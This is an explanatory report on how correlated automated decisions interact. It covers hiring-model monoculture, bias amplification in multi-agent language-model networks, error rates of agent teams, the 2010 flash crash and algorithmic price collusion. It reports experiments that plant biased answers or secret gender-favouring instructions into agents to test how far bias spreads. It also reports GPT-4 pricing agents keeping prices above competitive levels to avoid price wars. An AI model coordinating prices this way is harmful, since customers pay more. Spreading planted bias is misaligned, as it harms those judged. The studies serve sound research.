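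Employers may be right to reject the same applicant, since some applicants may be worse at most of the jobs. Bommasani and colleagues had no separate measure of applicants' quality. They compared their results with an experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large US companies. The companies' rejections were close to independent of each other. However, the researchers designed the résumés to be equally appealing, which removes an obvious reason for employers to agree. The experiment therefore can't show how much employers without a common vendor would agree about real applicants.

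Pooling results across positions can also hide bias against one group. US regulators may investigate if a group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the rate for the most-selected group. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But when Bommasani and colleagues checked each position separately, 10.6% of positions fell below the four-fifths standard for Black applicants by a statistically significant margin.

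Employers that use different language models may still make similar decisions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong on one leaderboard, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. The researchers also had 20 models rate résumés, and simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, 0.75²⁰ of applicants, or 0.3%, would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none.

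Those models date from 2024 or earlier. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested ten newer open-weight models by having each choose repeatedly between two synthetic job candidates. A candidate counted as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the rival more often than not. Coin flips would exclude about 1% of candidates. Base models, trained only to predict text, excluded 5.6%. After post-training, which turns base models into assistants, they excluded 17.3%.

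Most of that increase came from the models agreeing more about factors other than age, race and gender, probably skills and education. A higher exclusion rate is not in itself evidence of worse decisions, because each comparison rejects one candidate and even ten flawless judges would exclude half of the candidates. The age gap is harder to defend, because the post-trained models excluded 20.1% of older candidates and 14.5% of younger ones even though the profiles differed only in names and graduation dates.

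Another simulation by Kim and colleagues looked at hiring rather than interviews. Thirty firms each hired one of 60 applicants, so the choice of model affected who got the 30 jobs but not how many people were hired. When all the firms used the same model, the people they hired got jobs they liked better, because the applicants it favoured could choose among more offers. Sending more applications also helped less. Someone who sent 30 was about twice as likely to be hired as someone who sent one, compared with seven times as likely when firms chose at random. The firms did worse with one shared model than with a mix, and best with the latest model from each developer.

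Some recent work is more sceptical of the harm. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the welfare loss in one kind of hiring market and concludes that monoculture there seems to pose no serious risk to overall welfare. Raghavan, who helped start the debate in 2021, now argues that critics have overstated the problem. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that monoculture even raises the risk of systemic exclusion, though they accept that some other objections have merit. Still, overall welfare is a poor guide to how losses are distributed, because a market can fill its jobs efficiently while the same people lose out every time.

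### When one rejection leads to the next

In the hiring simulations, no model had access to another's decisions. A feedback loop begins when a rejection changes what the next employer sees. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that long unemployment lowers a person's chances of later interviews. If algorithms keep someone out of work for longer, the resulting résumé gap becomes a reason for the next rejection.

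To isolate the effect of such a loop, suppose that the ten employers use unrelated models, but each rejection in a row raises the chance of the next by ten percentage points. The chance starts at 20%, rises to 30% after one rejection, and reaches 100% after eight. The chance of ten rejections is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4 × … × 0.9 × 1 × 1, or about 0.36%. The loop alone makes ten rejections about 35,000 times as likely as they would be if the decisions were independent.

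In this loop, two equally good applicants can end up with very different results because one was unlucky with the first application. With a shared model and fixed information, an applicant gets the same answer everywhere, regardless of the order of the applications. The two problems also have different remedies. Using a wider variety of models would reduce the correlation between decisions but leave the loop in place. Hiding employment gaps from the models would weaken the loop, though a shared model would still give an applicant the same answer everywhere.

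Applicants' use of AI could create another loop. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) used 2,245 human-written résumés from before generative AI was common to test whether language models favoured their own versions over equivalent ones by humans or other models. It reports that this preference can distort hiring evaluations. Applicants who discover which model an employer uses then have a reason to write their résumés with it. If the employer later trains its screening system on the résumés of people it hired, that system may learn to prefer the same style. The experiment measured only the initial preference. The advantage of using the employer's model would disappear once every applicant used it.

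The environment in which models act can also weaken a consensus among them. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* studies a freight market where prices, capacities and ratings respond to the choices of language-model agents. On the first day, the agents agree as strongly as the theory of monoculture predicts, but whether their choices stay concentrated depends on the market's institutions, not on the mix of models. This makes sense because a popular carrier may run out of trucks or raise its prices, which sends customers elsewhere, while a rating system might bring it even more customers.

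Without such outside pressure, the agents may not make different choices on their own. The freight paper cites a 2026 experiment by Ballestero and colleagues that used coordination games, in which language models kept making similar choices even when the payoffs rewarded being different, while human players diverged.

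## Do groups of language-model agents amplify bias and errors or correct them?

In many newer systems, language-model agents read each other's answers directly. One agent might assess a loan application, another review the assessment and a third make the decision. The reviewer could catch a mistake in the assessment, or it could treat the mistake as evidence and pass it on with more confidence.

Even a simple majority vote removes scattered errors but amplifies common ones, because it strengthens whatever tendency most of the agents share. Suppose five agents answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is then right 68% of the time. If each agent is instead wrong 60% of the time, the majority is wrong 68% of the time.

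Real agents also exchange reasons, which makes the outcome harder to predict. Two research groups tested this in 2026 and reached rather different conclusions.

### Seventy forced choices

In *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm*, Li, Gao and Wang (2026) adapted 70 scenarios from a set Anthropic made to test for discrimination. Each scenario describes three people who differ in age, gender and race but are otherwise nearly identical, and asks which of them should have priority, for example for a work visa or a kidney transplant. The first agent assigns each person a probability, with the three adding up to 100%, and gives a reason. The next agent reads the scenario and the earlier reasons, then does the same.

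Li and colleagues measure bias with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. With three options, their formula gives two-thirds of the gap between the highest and lowest probabilities, so an even split scores 0 and complete certainty scores 0.667. In their example, one agent answers 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, which scores 0.267, and the next answers 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, which scores 0.400. The paper also contains a version scaled to a maximum of 1, which would give 0.4 and 0.6, but the ratio between the scores is the same. The "relative Gini" is an agent's average score divided by the first agent's.

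In a chain of four identical agents, the bias score rose for seven of the eight models. GPT-4o-mini's score rose from 0.099 to 0.163, so the average gap between the most and least favoured person grew from about 15 percentage points to 24. The exception was Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose score fell from 0.149 to 0.119.

Giving the agents different professions (doctor, engineer, lawyer and merchant) did not stop the growth. When DeepSeek-R1 agents were instead given different tasks, the score rose from 0.271 for the judge to 0.356 for the analyst, fell to 0.261 for the "reflector", who reviewed the others' reasoning, and rose again to 0.304 for the summariser. The reflector did not remove the growth with every model, and Li and colleagues did not report a chain that ended with the reflector.

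They also tested depth by connecting four groups of agents in series. With GPT-4o, the score started at 0.067 and was 0.133, 0.158, 0.156 and 0.160 after the four groups in turn. The gain was about 2 in the first group, 1.2 in the second and close to 1 after that. For all four models in this test, the first group produced more than half of the total rise. Deeper systems ended up with higher scores, but the bias mostly levelled off instead of compounding.

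A mix of GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1 fell between the two models used alone. After four iterations, the relative Gini was 1.44 for the mix, 2.04 for GPT-4o-mini and 1.20 for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 looks better on this ratio than it is, because its first answers were much more lopsided. In a similar network, its first agent scored 0.259, compared with 0.086 for GPT-4o-mini's, so its answers would still be more extreme after the smaller increase.

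Li and colleagues' tables give little support for their claim that fully connected networks often amplified bias the most. Averaged over the eight models, the last agent's score was about 1.6 times the first agent's in the fully connected network and 1.7 times in a four-agent chain with a similar mix of roles. With DeepSeek-R1, the score rose 8% in the fully connected network and 40% in the chain.

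### What the Gini score counts as bias

This measure uses an even split as its baseline, so any growth in confidence counts as bias. In one kidney scenario with patients aged 50, 80 and 90, the first agent gave the 50-year-old 80%, arguing that a younger patient would benefit for longer. The last agent gave the same patient 90%, and the Gini score rose from 0.467 to 0.6. Some people would call this age discrimination, and others a defensible medical judgement that the agents became surer of.

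The prompts also tell the agents to consider age, race and gender, and give them little other information to base a decision on. An agent that gives each person a third is arguably disobeying that instruction. Most of the models date from 2024 or early 2025.

A higher score also doesn't show that the system favours any group. If the agents strongly preferred the youngest person in half of the scenarios and the oldest in the other half, the score would be high even though they favoured neither overall. Li and colleagues counted the final choices of one four-agent chain and found that it tended to favour younger people, women and Black people. That is better evidence of bias in the usual sense, but they don't report the same count for the first agent, so it is unclear how much of the bias the chain added.

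An example from Li and colleagues shows how an outside document can bias a whole chain of agents. Three visa applicants were 40, 60 and 90 years old, and without extra information a Gemini model gave them 40%, 30% and 30%. The researchers then added the sentence "Innovative achievements are often accomplished by young people in society." The first agent now gave the youngest applicant 60% and the oldest 10%, and the next agent changed this to 70% and 10%, where it stayed. Li and colleagues call this a cascade, but most of the change came from the first agent, which widened the gap between the youngest and the oldest from 10 points to 50. The other three agents widened it only to 60, and they mattered mainly because none of them corrected the first.

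### Planting a biased answer

In *Corrupting Ties*, Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues (2026) put a known bias into a network and tracked where it went. Five copies of a model answered questions about real records: whether someone earns more than $50,000, will reoffend within two years, or will return to hospital within 30 days. Each dataset had 1,000 cases, split equally between men and women and between true and false answers.

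The researchers ran each network normally, then ran it again, replacing some agents' answers. The planted answer was always "true" for a man and "false" for a woman, with a crude justification such as "It is well known that women don't earn that much money." The affected agents gave their own answers again in later rounds.

The five topologies, or patterns of who receives whose answer, worked like this:

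- **Chain:** each agent sees only the previous agent's answer, and the last one decides.
- **Cycle:** the same as a chain, except that the last answer goes back to the first agent, which then makes the final decision.
- **Star:** a central agent answers, four others respond to it, and the central agent decides.
- **Fully connected:** all five answer independently, then revise their answers twice after seeing everyone else's, and the majority wins.
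- **Mesh:** the same as fully connected, except that each agent sees only three of the others.

One measure, the equal opportunity difference, is the gap between the groups in how often the system recognises a true "yes". If it identifies 80% of the high-earning men and 70% of the high-earning women, the difference is 0.10. Planting a single answer increased this difference by up to 0.70 in a chain and 0.61 in a cycle. In a fully connected network, the largest increase was 0.25, with planted answers from four of the five agents. All three figures come from Qwen3-8B, an older and smaller model that was among the most affected by planted answers. The difference changed much less for most of the other models.

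Where answers were planted often mattered more than how many were planted. In a star network of Qwen3-8B agents, replacing the central agent's first answer changed about 27% of the outer agents' answers and 22% of the central agent's own final decisions. Replacing one to three outer answers changed almost nothing, but replacing all four changed about 13.5% of the final decisions. In chains, planted answers generally did more damage the closer they were to the end, because fewer agents remained to correct them.

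Closing a chain of agents into a cycle reduced the effect of bias on the final decision, wherever the bias entered. In a cycle, the deciding agent has already given its own answer and can compare it with what comes back. A biased answer planted immediately before the final step changed only 14% of decisions, while one planted an agent earlier changed 28%. Chataigner and colleagues suggest that the final agent can recognise an openly sexist justification but not another agent's more polished version of it. If so, tests with crude bias underestimate the effect of subtler bias.

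The fully connected and mesh networks had more connections, but they also decided by majority vote, whereas a single agent decided in the other networks. With four planted answers in one mesh, about 10% of the individual answers changed but only 5% of the majority decisions did. Voting therefore explains part of the safety advantage, but not all of it, because few individual agents changed their answers when there were one to three planted answers.

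### Four ways to respond

Chataigner and colleagues also checked whether changed answers moved towards the planted bias. They describe four types of response:

| Response | Do answers change? | In which direction? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insensitive | Rarely | – | Gemma-4-26B in connected networks |
| Sensitive but undirected | Often | No consistent direction | Gemma-4-12B in chains |
| Bias-adopting | Often | Towards the planted bias | Qwen3-8B |
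| Bias-counteracting | Often | Away from it | Gemma-4-26B in chains |

The same model can appear twice, so each response is specific to a model in a particular network. To check that Qwen3-8B was following the bias, the researchers also planted random answers. These also changed many decisions but caused little movement towards the planted answers.

An audit that looks only at group averages would miss some of these effects on individuals. In a chain of Gemma-4-12B agents, a planted answer reversed up to 20% of the final decisions, but the equal opportunity difference hardly changed because the reversals largely offset one another.

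Reading the agents' explanations may not help either. In income cases where Qwen3-8B switched to the biased answer, its agents dismissed capital gains and education as insufficient evidence for women, though they had accepted both before. For men, they accepted evidence they had previously found too weak. Some agents explicitly rejected reasoning based on gender but still reversed their decision.

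### Why the results differ

Chains performed badly in both experiments. The results differ mainly for connected networks, a term that refers to a different design in each experiment. In Li and colleagues' fully connected network, information runs one way from a single judge to a summariser, so every agent after the judge starts from the judge's opinion. In Chataigner and colleagues' version, five agents form their own opinions before they see anyone else's.

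The tasks also differ. A record of someone's education, job and working hours gives each agent a reason to return to its original answer. An agent choosing among three equally qualified visa applicants has no such reason, so it can easily treat the previous agent's preference as the best available argument.

The origin of the bias probably matters as well. Most agents start out disagreeing with an answer planted from outside. But all copies of a model are likely to share a spontaneous preference, in which case discussion and voting would both reinforce it.

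Finally, the measures can give different results for the same conversation. If an earlier agent gives one candidate 60% and the last agent in the chain gives the same candidate 90%, the Gini score more than doubles, but the decision stays the same, so Chataigner and colleagues' measure shows no change. No experiment here varies just one of these factors, so it is hard to know how much each contributes.

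Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested more capable models in *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*. They had agents predict whether students would pass a course, a task with a correct answer. To create bias, they secretly instructed agents to favour one gender in borderline cases. They measured the resulting shift by adding the fall in the favoured group's predicted failure rate to the rise in the other group's.

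The largest system Wu and colleagues tested had one agent that explained patterns in the data, one that made predictions and one that judged disputes. With Gemini 3, biasing these agents one at a time in favour of women produced shifts of 0.103, 0.077 and 0.008, or 0.188 in total. Biasing all three at once produced a shift of 0.366, almost twice as much. Wu and colleagues conclude that interacting agents amplify bias beyond the sum of their separate effects. In the same table, however, the joint effect exceeded the sum for only two of the five models, Gemini 3 and (by a small margin) GPT-5.4. For the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen models, it was smaller than the sum.

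Compared with a single biased agent working alone, a pair of biased agents had no consistent effect on the size of the shift, while the full system with every agent biased produced a smaller shift in both directions. When the instructions favoured women, the average shift towards women across the five models was 0.246 for the lone agent, 0.225 for the pair and 0.157 for the full system. When the instructions favoured men, the corresponding figures were 0.095, 0.134 and 0.068. The full system's shift was probably smaller because it also contained an ordinary statistical model that the instructions couldn't affect.

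### Bias that a single agent doesn't show

A group can also develop a bias that a standard test of its members would miss. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) describes an experiment in which 24 agents play a naming game. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each pick a letter from a list of ten. They gain points if the letters match and lose points otherwise. Each agent has a record of only its last five interactions and isn't told that it belongs to a larger group.

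With three of the four models, the whole group settled on one letter by about the fifteenth round. No letter is better than another, so each should win about a tenth of the time over many games, but some won far more often. For two of the models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2, the agents' initial choices showed no significant preference that could explain this.

To find the cause, Ashery and colleagues reduced the list to two letters, such as M and Q. Agents almost always repeated their letter after a success and switched after a failure. At first they treated the letters alike, but after two failures with one particular sequence of letters, they chose M 85% of the time. After the same sequence with M and Q swapped, they chose Q only 45% of the time. This small advantage made M more common, so agents who chose it succeeded more often, and M became still more common.

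Calling these agents individually unbiased is therefore slightly misleading. Each started out unbiased, with an empty memory, but became biased once it had a certain history. Those histories came from the group, and coordination amplified the bias. A shared preference for a letter is harmless, but agents that learn a convention for ranking job applicants could plausibly drift in the same way.

Once a group had settled on a letter, a large enough minority that always used the other one could overturn the convention. Overturning the group's preferred letter took a larger minority. *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (Berjawi, Fenza and Khatoun, 2026) likewise reports that a small percentage of agents with fixed, extreme opinions significantly shifted the opinions of the rest. The weak effect of one to three planted answers in connected networks doesn't necessarily conflict with these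 results, because those agents gave a biased answer once and then reconsidered, whereas a committed minority keeps repeating its answer.

### Does a team make 17 times as many errors?

Teams of agents can amplify ordinary mistakes, according to *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025). The paper compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web research and software repair, for 260 combinations of model, task and team. It reports that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and centrally coordinated agents 4.4 times.

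The factor of 17.2 does not mean that independent teams fail 17.2 times as often as single agents. The single agents failed 53.4% of the tasks on average, so even a team that failed every task would fail only 1.87 times as often. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) proves that if n agents work on separate parts of a task, make independent errors, and any error spoils the result, they can raise the chance of failure at most n-fold. For example, three agents that each fail 10% of the time produce at least one failure 27% of the time. Kim and colleagues' independent teams had three agents, so under those conditions they could fail at most three times as often as a single agent.

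Kim and colleagues define two factors. The task-level factor is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, which they put at roughly 1.1 to 1.3. The 17.2 and 4.4 are "trace-level" factors, which are estimates of how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the text that agents generate while working. The table lists them beside the average success rates, from which the relative failure rates can be calculated.

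| Arrangement | How the agents communicate | Tasks solved | Failures relative to one agent | Trace-level factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | – | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | They don't; a final step joins their answers | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | They debate with each other | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | Through a coordinator | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | Through a coordinator and directly | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

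The trace-level factor predicts task success poorly. Decentralised teams had the second-highest factor and solved the most tasks. When Kim and colleagues used the factor alongside other team properties to predict performance, it had no significant effect of its own.

The finding that independent teams ranked last is more believable, though the design partly explains it. The final step joined the three answers without comparing them or taking a vote, so nothing could remove a mistake. Teams that checked their agents' work through a coordinator or a debate reduced factual errors by 22.7% on average, while independent teams increased them by 4.6%. Coordinators were especially good at catching omissions, such as an agent forgetting a fact it had already established.

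Teams that made fewer factual errors did not reliably complete more tasks, because each team had the same total budget as a single agent and used part of it on messages. In financial analysis, where agents could examine regulation, company filings and operations separately, centralised teams did 81% better than one agent. In a Minecraft planning task, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than one agent. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the object in three steps. A team divided the work into researching the recipe, checking the inventory and crafting, although only the crafting needed an agent.

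Kim and colleagues repeated the web research test on three newer models, with mixed results for independent teams. With GPT-5.2, an independent team solved 35% of the tasks, compared with 45% for a single agent. The independent team did better than the single agent with Gemini 3 Pro (40% to 36%) and slightly better with Gemini 3 Flash. Centralised teams beat the single agent with all three models. The advantage of having an agent check the work therefore seems to carry over to newer models more consistently than the disadvantage of working separately.

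### Safeguards with some evidence behind them

The easiest safeguard is to have agents answer independently before they see anyone else's answer. In Chataigner and colleagues' fully connected networks, a planted answer attributed to an agent had less effect on that agent if it had already given its own answer in an earlier round. In chains, sending the result back to an agent that had already formed its own opinion also helped. The agents most worth checking are the one at the centre of a star network and those just before the final decision.

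A source of judgement outside the language models can help more. In Wu and colleagues' largest system, a conventional statistical model also made a prediction. If this agreed with the predicting agent's, the system used the statistical model's probability. Otherwise, the judging agent decided. Compared with the two-agent system, this reduced the shift caused by a single biased predicting agent by 74% on average. When every agent was biased, the reduction was only about 30%, because the two predictions disagreed more often and the judging agent, which decided those cases, was also biased.

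Agents may also need to see less of the conversation. Li and colleagues compared chains in which agents read every earlier opinion with chains in which they read only the latest. Scores rose in both, but more with the full history. This is the closest evidence here on shared memory, in which many agents read and add to a common record. The study tested only two models and four agents, and a real shared memory would last much longer and could preserve corrections as well as mistakes. Restricting the history can also make omissions harder to catch, since Kim and colleagues' coordinators caught them by drawing on the work of several agents.

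The evidence for mixing different models is weaker than the practice's popularity suggests. Li and colleagues' mixed network still amplified its initial preferences. *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (Bosnjakovic, 2026) tested 18 models from six developers on traits such as sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whoever is speaking. Models from the same developer often differed widely, but the developers' averages ranked in a fairly consistent order across 14 failings. This is some reason for caution about using one company's models to review each other, but Bosnjakovic stresses that mixing companies is not an established remedy either. He also found that newer models from four developers were less sycophantic than older ones. Li and colleagues attribute the amplification in their chains to sycophancy, so newer models might amplify preferences less, though Bosnjakovic did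 not test them in groups.

Because models respond so differently, a deployer has to test its own system with the agents arranged as they are in use. Chataigner and colleagues' method requires only the ability to replace an agent's answer and rerun the system, not access to a model's internals. Some models change many answers between runs even when no answer has been replaced, so the test also needs repeat runs without replacements for comparison. The naming game results suggest also testing each agent with a realistic history of earlier interactions, because an agent that looks neutral with an empty memory may not stay neutral in use.

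## What has happened when real automated systems interacted?

The evidence about real systems consists of reconstructions, some of them written by the companies responsible. Researchers can't rerun a day on the stock market the way they can rerun a laboratory network with one answer replaced to see what changes. Useful questions about each case are whether there was a feedback loop, what each deployer intended, who could have foreseen the outcome, and who was held accountable.

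### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices, already down on bad news about European debt, fell another 5–6% within minutes, then rebounded almost as quickly. The staffs of two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a further fall. E-minis are futures contracts that follow the S&P 500 share index. The company's program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how little time the sale took.

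The New York Times, quoted in the blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010), identified the seller as Waddell & Reed. Barclays Capital supplied the program and Waddell & Reed chose its settings, so the developer and the deployer were different companies.

Very fast automated traders bought many of the first contracts and soon resold them, often to each other. That raised the trading volume, and the fund's program responded by selling faster. The economist Donald Marron called this positive feedback in *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010).

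The 9% rule alone could not have made the program's selling escalate. If nobody else had reacted, each contract sold would have raised the program's sales in the next minute by 0.09 of a contract, a gain of 0.09. For the gain to exceed one, each contract sold had to lead to more than 11 contracts of trading in total (1 ÷ 0.09 ≈ 11.1). Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, the fast traders traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings, or about 135 traded for every one kept. Volume had therefore become a very poor guide to how many contracts the market could absorb, though this ratio doesn't show how much trading each of the fund's sales caused.

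By then the E-mini had lost more than 5% in four and a half minutes, and offers to buy it had shrunk to less than 1% of that morning's level. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Buyers came back, and the price steadied, then rose.

The fund's program kept selling during the recovery. It had sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before 2:45, and it sold the remaining 40,000 by about 2:51, at more than twice the earlier rate. The sales alone therefore can't explain the crash, and they did far more damage when there were few buyers.

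Trading in individual shares broke down in a different way. Many firms' systems were built to pause trading after a sharp price move. Each pause protected the firm that used it, but together they removed buyers just as sell orders arrived. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000, because the only remaining offers were placeholders that nobody expected to be used. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% above or below those at 2:40.

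### Did the fast traders cause it?

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) examined every E-mini transaction on the day of the crash and the three days before. They classified 16 of more than 15,000 accounts as high-frequency traders, based on how often the accounts traded and how few contracts they held. According to the regulators, investors selling to reduce their holdings sold about 30,000 more contracts than investors buying to increase theirs bought. The high-frequency traders were never willing to hold more than about 4,000.

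On the days before the crash, the fast traders' purchases and sales followed price changes in a regular pattern. Kirilenko and colleagues found no significant change in this pattern while prices were collapsing, but they did find a change among slower market makers. This counts against the view that the fast traders caused the crash by suddenly behaving differently.

The fast traders could still have played a part in the crash. Shortly before the pause, they sold about 2,000 contracts aggressively while the price fell considerably further. In a 2014 version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that fast traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it. A program that keeps the same rule can amplify a deviation when conditions change, and the booksellers' programs on Amazon never changed their rules either. The two accounts of the crash are not fully independent, because the regulators'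 report drew partly on an early draft of this paper.

### Who answered for the crash

Waddell & Reed could have foreseen some of the damage. It had made a sale of this size within the previous year, combining manual trading with programs that took price and time into account. The first 75,000 contracts of that sale took more than five hours to sell. On 6 May it sold the same number in 20 minutes, in a nervous market. It could hardly have foreseen that shares in well-known companies would trade for a penny. The fund said that it had not intentionally disrupted the markets, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). In *Crash Cart* (2010), CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton concluded that there was "no one culprit".

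Five years later, British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from London. He had placed orders he intended to cancel so that other traders would misjudge supply and demand, a practice called spoofing. In a settlement announced by the CFTC (2016), he admitted manipulating the E-mini on at least 12 days, including the day of the crash, and accepted more than $38 million in penalties and a permanent trading ban. He also pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. After prosecutors praised his help in identifying other cheats, a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention (*Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing*, Los Angeles Times, 2020).

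Sarao was convicted of deceiving other traders, which is an offence whether or not a crash follows. The regulators' 2010 summary of events doesn't mention spoofing, and the Los Angeles Times reported only that his trades may have contributed to the crash. His conviction therefore does little to establish who was responsible for the interaction between the fund's program and the fast traders.

Regulators had more success limiting the feedback loop. The existing circuit breakers, which halt the whole market after a large fall, had not been triggered because the Dow Jones index's 9.16% drop was below their threshold, SEC chair Mary Schapiro (2010) told the Senate. From June 2010, exchanges paused trading for five minutes in any S&P 500 share that moved 10% within five minutes. That September, the SEC approved changes to the circuit breakers and to the rules for cancelling erroneous trades (Federal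 Register, 2010). A system introduced in 2013 blocks trades outside a moving band around the recent price. Regulators also lowered the threshold for a market-wide halt to a 7% fall.

A circuit breaker can stop trading before anyone has identified the cause or who is responsible, but the halts can create problems of their own. On 24 August 2015, the newer circuit-breaker system halted trading almost 1,300 times, mostly in exchange-traded funds. Traders struggled to price the funds while some of the shares in them had stopped trading.

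### How prices can rise without an agreement

Everyone noticed the flash crash. A loop between pricing programs may go unnoticed because it keeps prices stable, but at too high a level.

Suppose two petrol stations each earn €1,000 a day when both charge a high price and €600 when both charge a low one. A station that undercuts its rival earns €1,500 a day until the rival matches the low price, and both then charge that price for a week. If the rival takes a week to respond, the first station gains 7 × €500 = €3,500 and then loses 7 × €400 = €2,800, so undercutting is profitable. If the rival's software responds after an hour, the gain is about €21 and the loss is still €2,800. Each station then earns more by keeping its price high, even though the two have made no agreement.

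The feedback here dampens deviations. A price cut triggers a response that makes the cut unprofitable, and prices return to the high level, which leaves customers worse off than they would be if the loop were less stable.

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether simple learning programs would find such a strategy on their own. The programs used Q-learning, which keeps a table of the long-run profit expected from each action and updates it by trial and error. Two sellers repeatedly chose from 15 prices, remembering only the prices from the previous round. With a unit cost of 1, ordinary competition would produce a price of about 1.47, while a monopolist controlling both products would charge about 1.92.

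Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome with

profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit),

which is 0 under ordinary competition and 1 under perfect collusion. Competitive profit per seller was about 0.22 a round and monopoly profit about 0.34. In the main experiment the gain averaged 85%, or a profit of about 0.32. It fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four, so more competitors helped but did not restore competition.

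High prices alone could mean that the programs had failed to learn. To check, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its price in response, and both then returned to the earlier level over several rounds. This pattern is consistent with a strategy of punishing price cuts. Other economists dispute this reading, because the result can depend on how much the programs experiment while learning. Learning also took hundreds of thousands of rounds, or centuries at one round a day, though a firm could train its software in a simulation first.

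Language models don't need that much practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had agents based on GPT-4 set prices in a similar market. They told the agents to pursue long-run profit and did not mention collusion, yet prices soon rose above the competitive level. Prices rose less when the instructions added that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Some agents' written plans gave avoiding a price war as a reason for keeping prices up. A deployer could therefore raise prices unintentionally through the wording of its instructions, without knowing how the competitor had instructed its own agent.

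The best-known field evidence comes from Germany, where petrol stations must report every price change to a public database. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied stations after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. Adopting the software raised margins by 9% on average, but not at stations without a local competitor. Where two stations competed, margins did not rise if only one adopted the software, but rose by 28% if both did. The increase began about a year after both had adopted, which is consistent with the programs gradually learning not to undercut each other.

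The researchers had no list of stations that used the software, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how often stations changed their prices and how quickly they responded to competitors. They may have misclassified some stations, and a station that adopts new software may change other things as well. To reduce the second problem, they relied on whether the rest of a station's brand was adopting, which a local manager doesn't control. The contrast between one adopter and two is harder to explain away, because software that only forecast demand better should have helped a lone adopter too.

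### What competition law can reach

US law prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, and European Union law prohibits agreements and "concerted practices". Both generally require some form of contact or understanding between competitors. A firm that watches its rival's public price and decides not to undercut it acts lawfully, even if customers pay as much as they would under a cartel. The rule is practical, because a court could hardly order a shop to ignore its competitors' prices.

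Legal responsibility is easy to assign when people agree on prices first and then use software to carry out the agreement. David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon, pleaded guilty in the United States in 2015 after he and other sellers had agreed on prices and set their algorithms to maintain them. At the German stations, Assad and colleagues found higher margins but no evidence of any agreement, so a court would have had no agreement to examine. Each owner had bought software for the ordinary purpose of making more money. The software's vendors were probably best placed to foresee the combined effect, because they could see how many competitors were using it.

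In the United States, RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department and eight states sued the company in August 2024, alleging that it collected private data on leases and occupancy from competing landlords and used it to recommend rents to all of them. RealPage denied wrongdoing. If the allegation is true, the feedback loop was unusually direct, because one month's rents became data for the next month's recommendations. Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim estimated in a study of apartment buildings that coordination through such software raised monthly rents by about $25.

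In November 2025, the Justice Department and RealPage proposed a settlement without a fine or an admission of liability. RealPage would stop using competitors' private data to set current rents and would train its models only on private data at least 12 months old, under a court-appointed monitor. As at the petrol stations, the delay matters because software can't punish a rent cut when the data on it arrives about a year later. In a separate class action by tenants, more than two dozen property companies had agreed by then to pay over $141 million, including $50 million from Greystar, the largest US apartment manager.

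These settlements depended on the alleged exchange of private information. Guests sued Las Vegas hotels that used the same pricing software, but they no longer claimed that it pooled the hotels' confidential data when a federal appeals court ruled for the hotels in August 2025. The court held that licensing the same product did not in itself restrain competition. Competing agents that read only public prices are even further from what the law prohibits, although some US states have begun to legislate on pricing algorithms.

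### A message board for 1,200 agents

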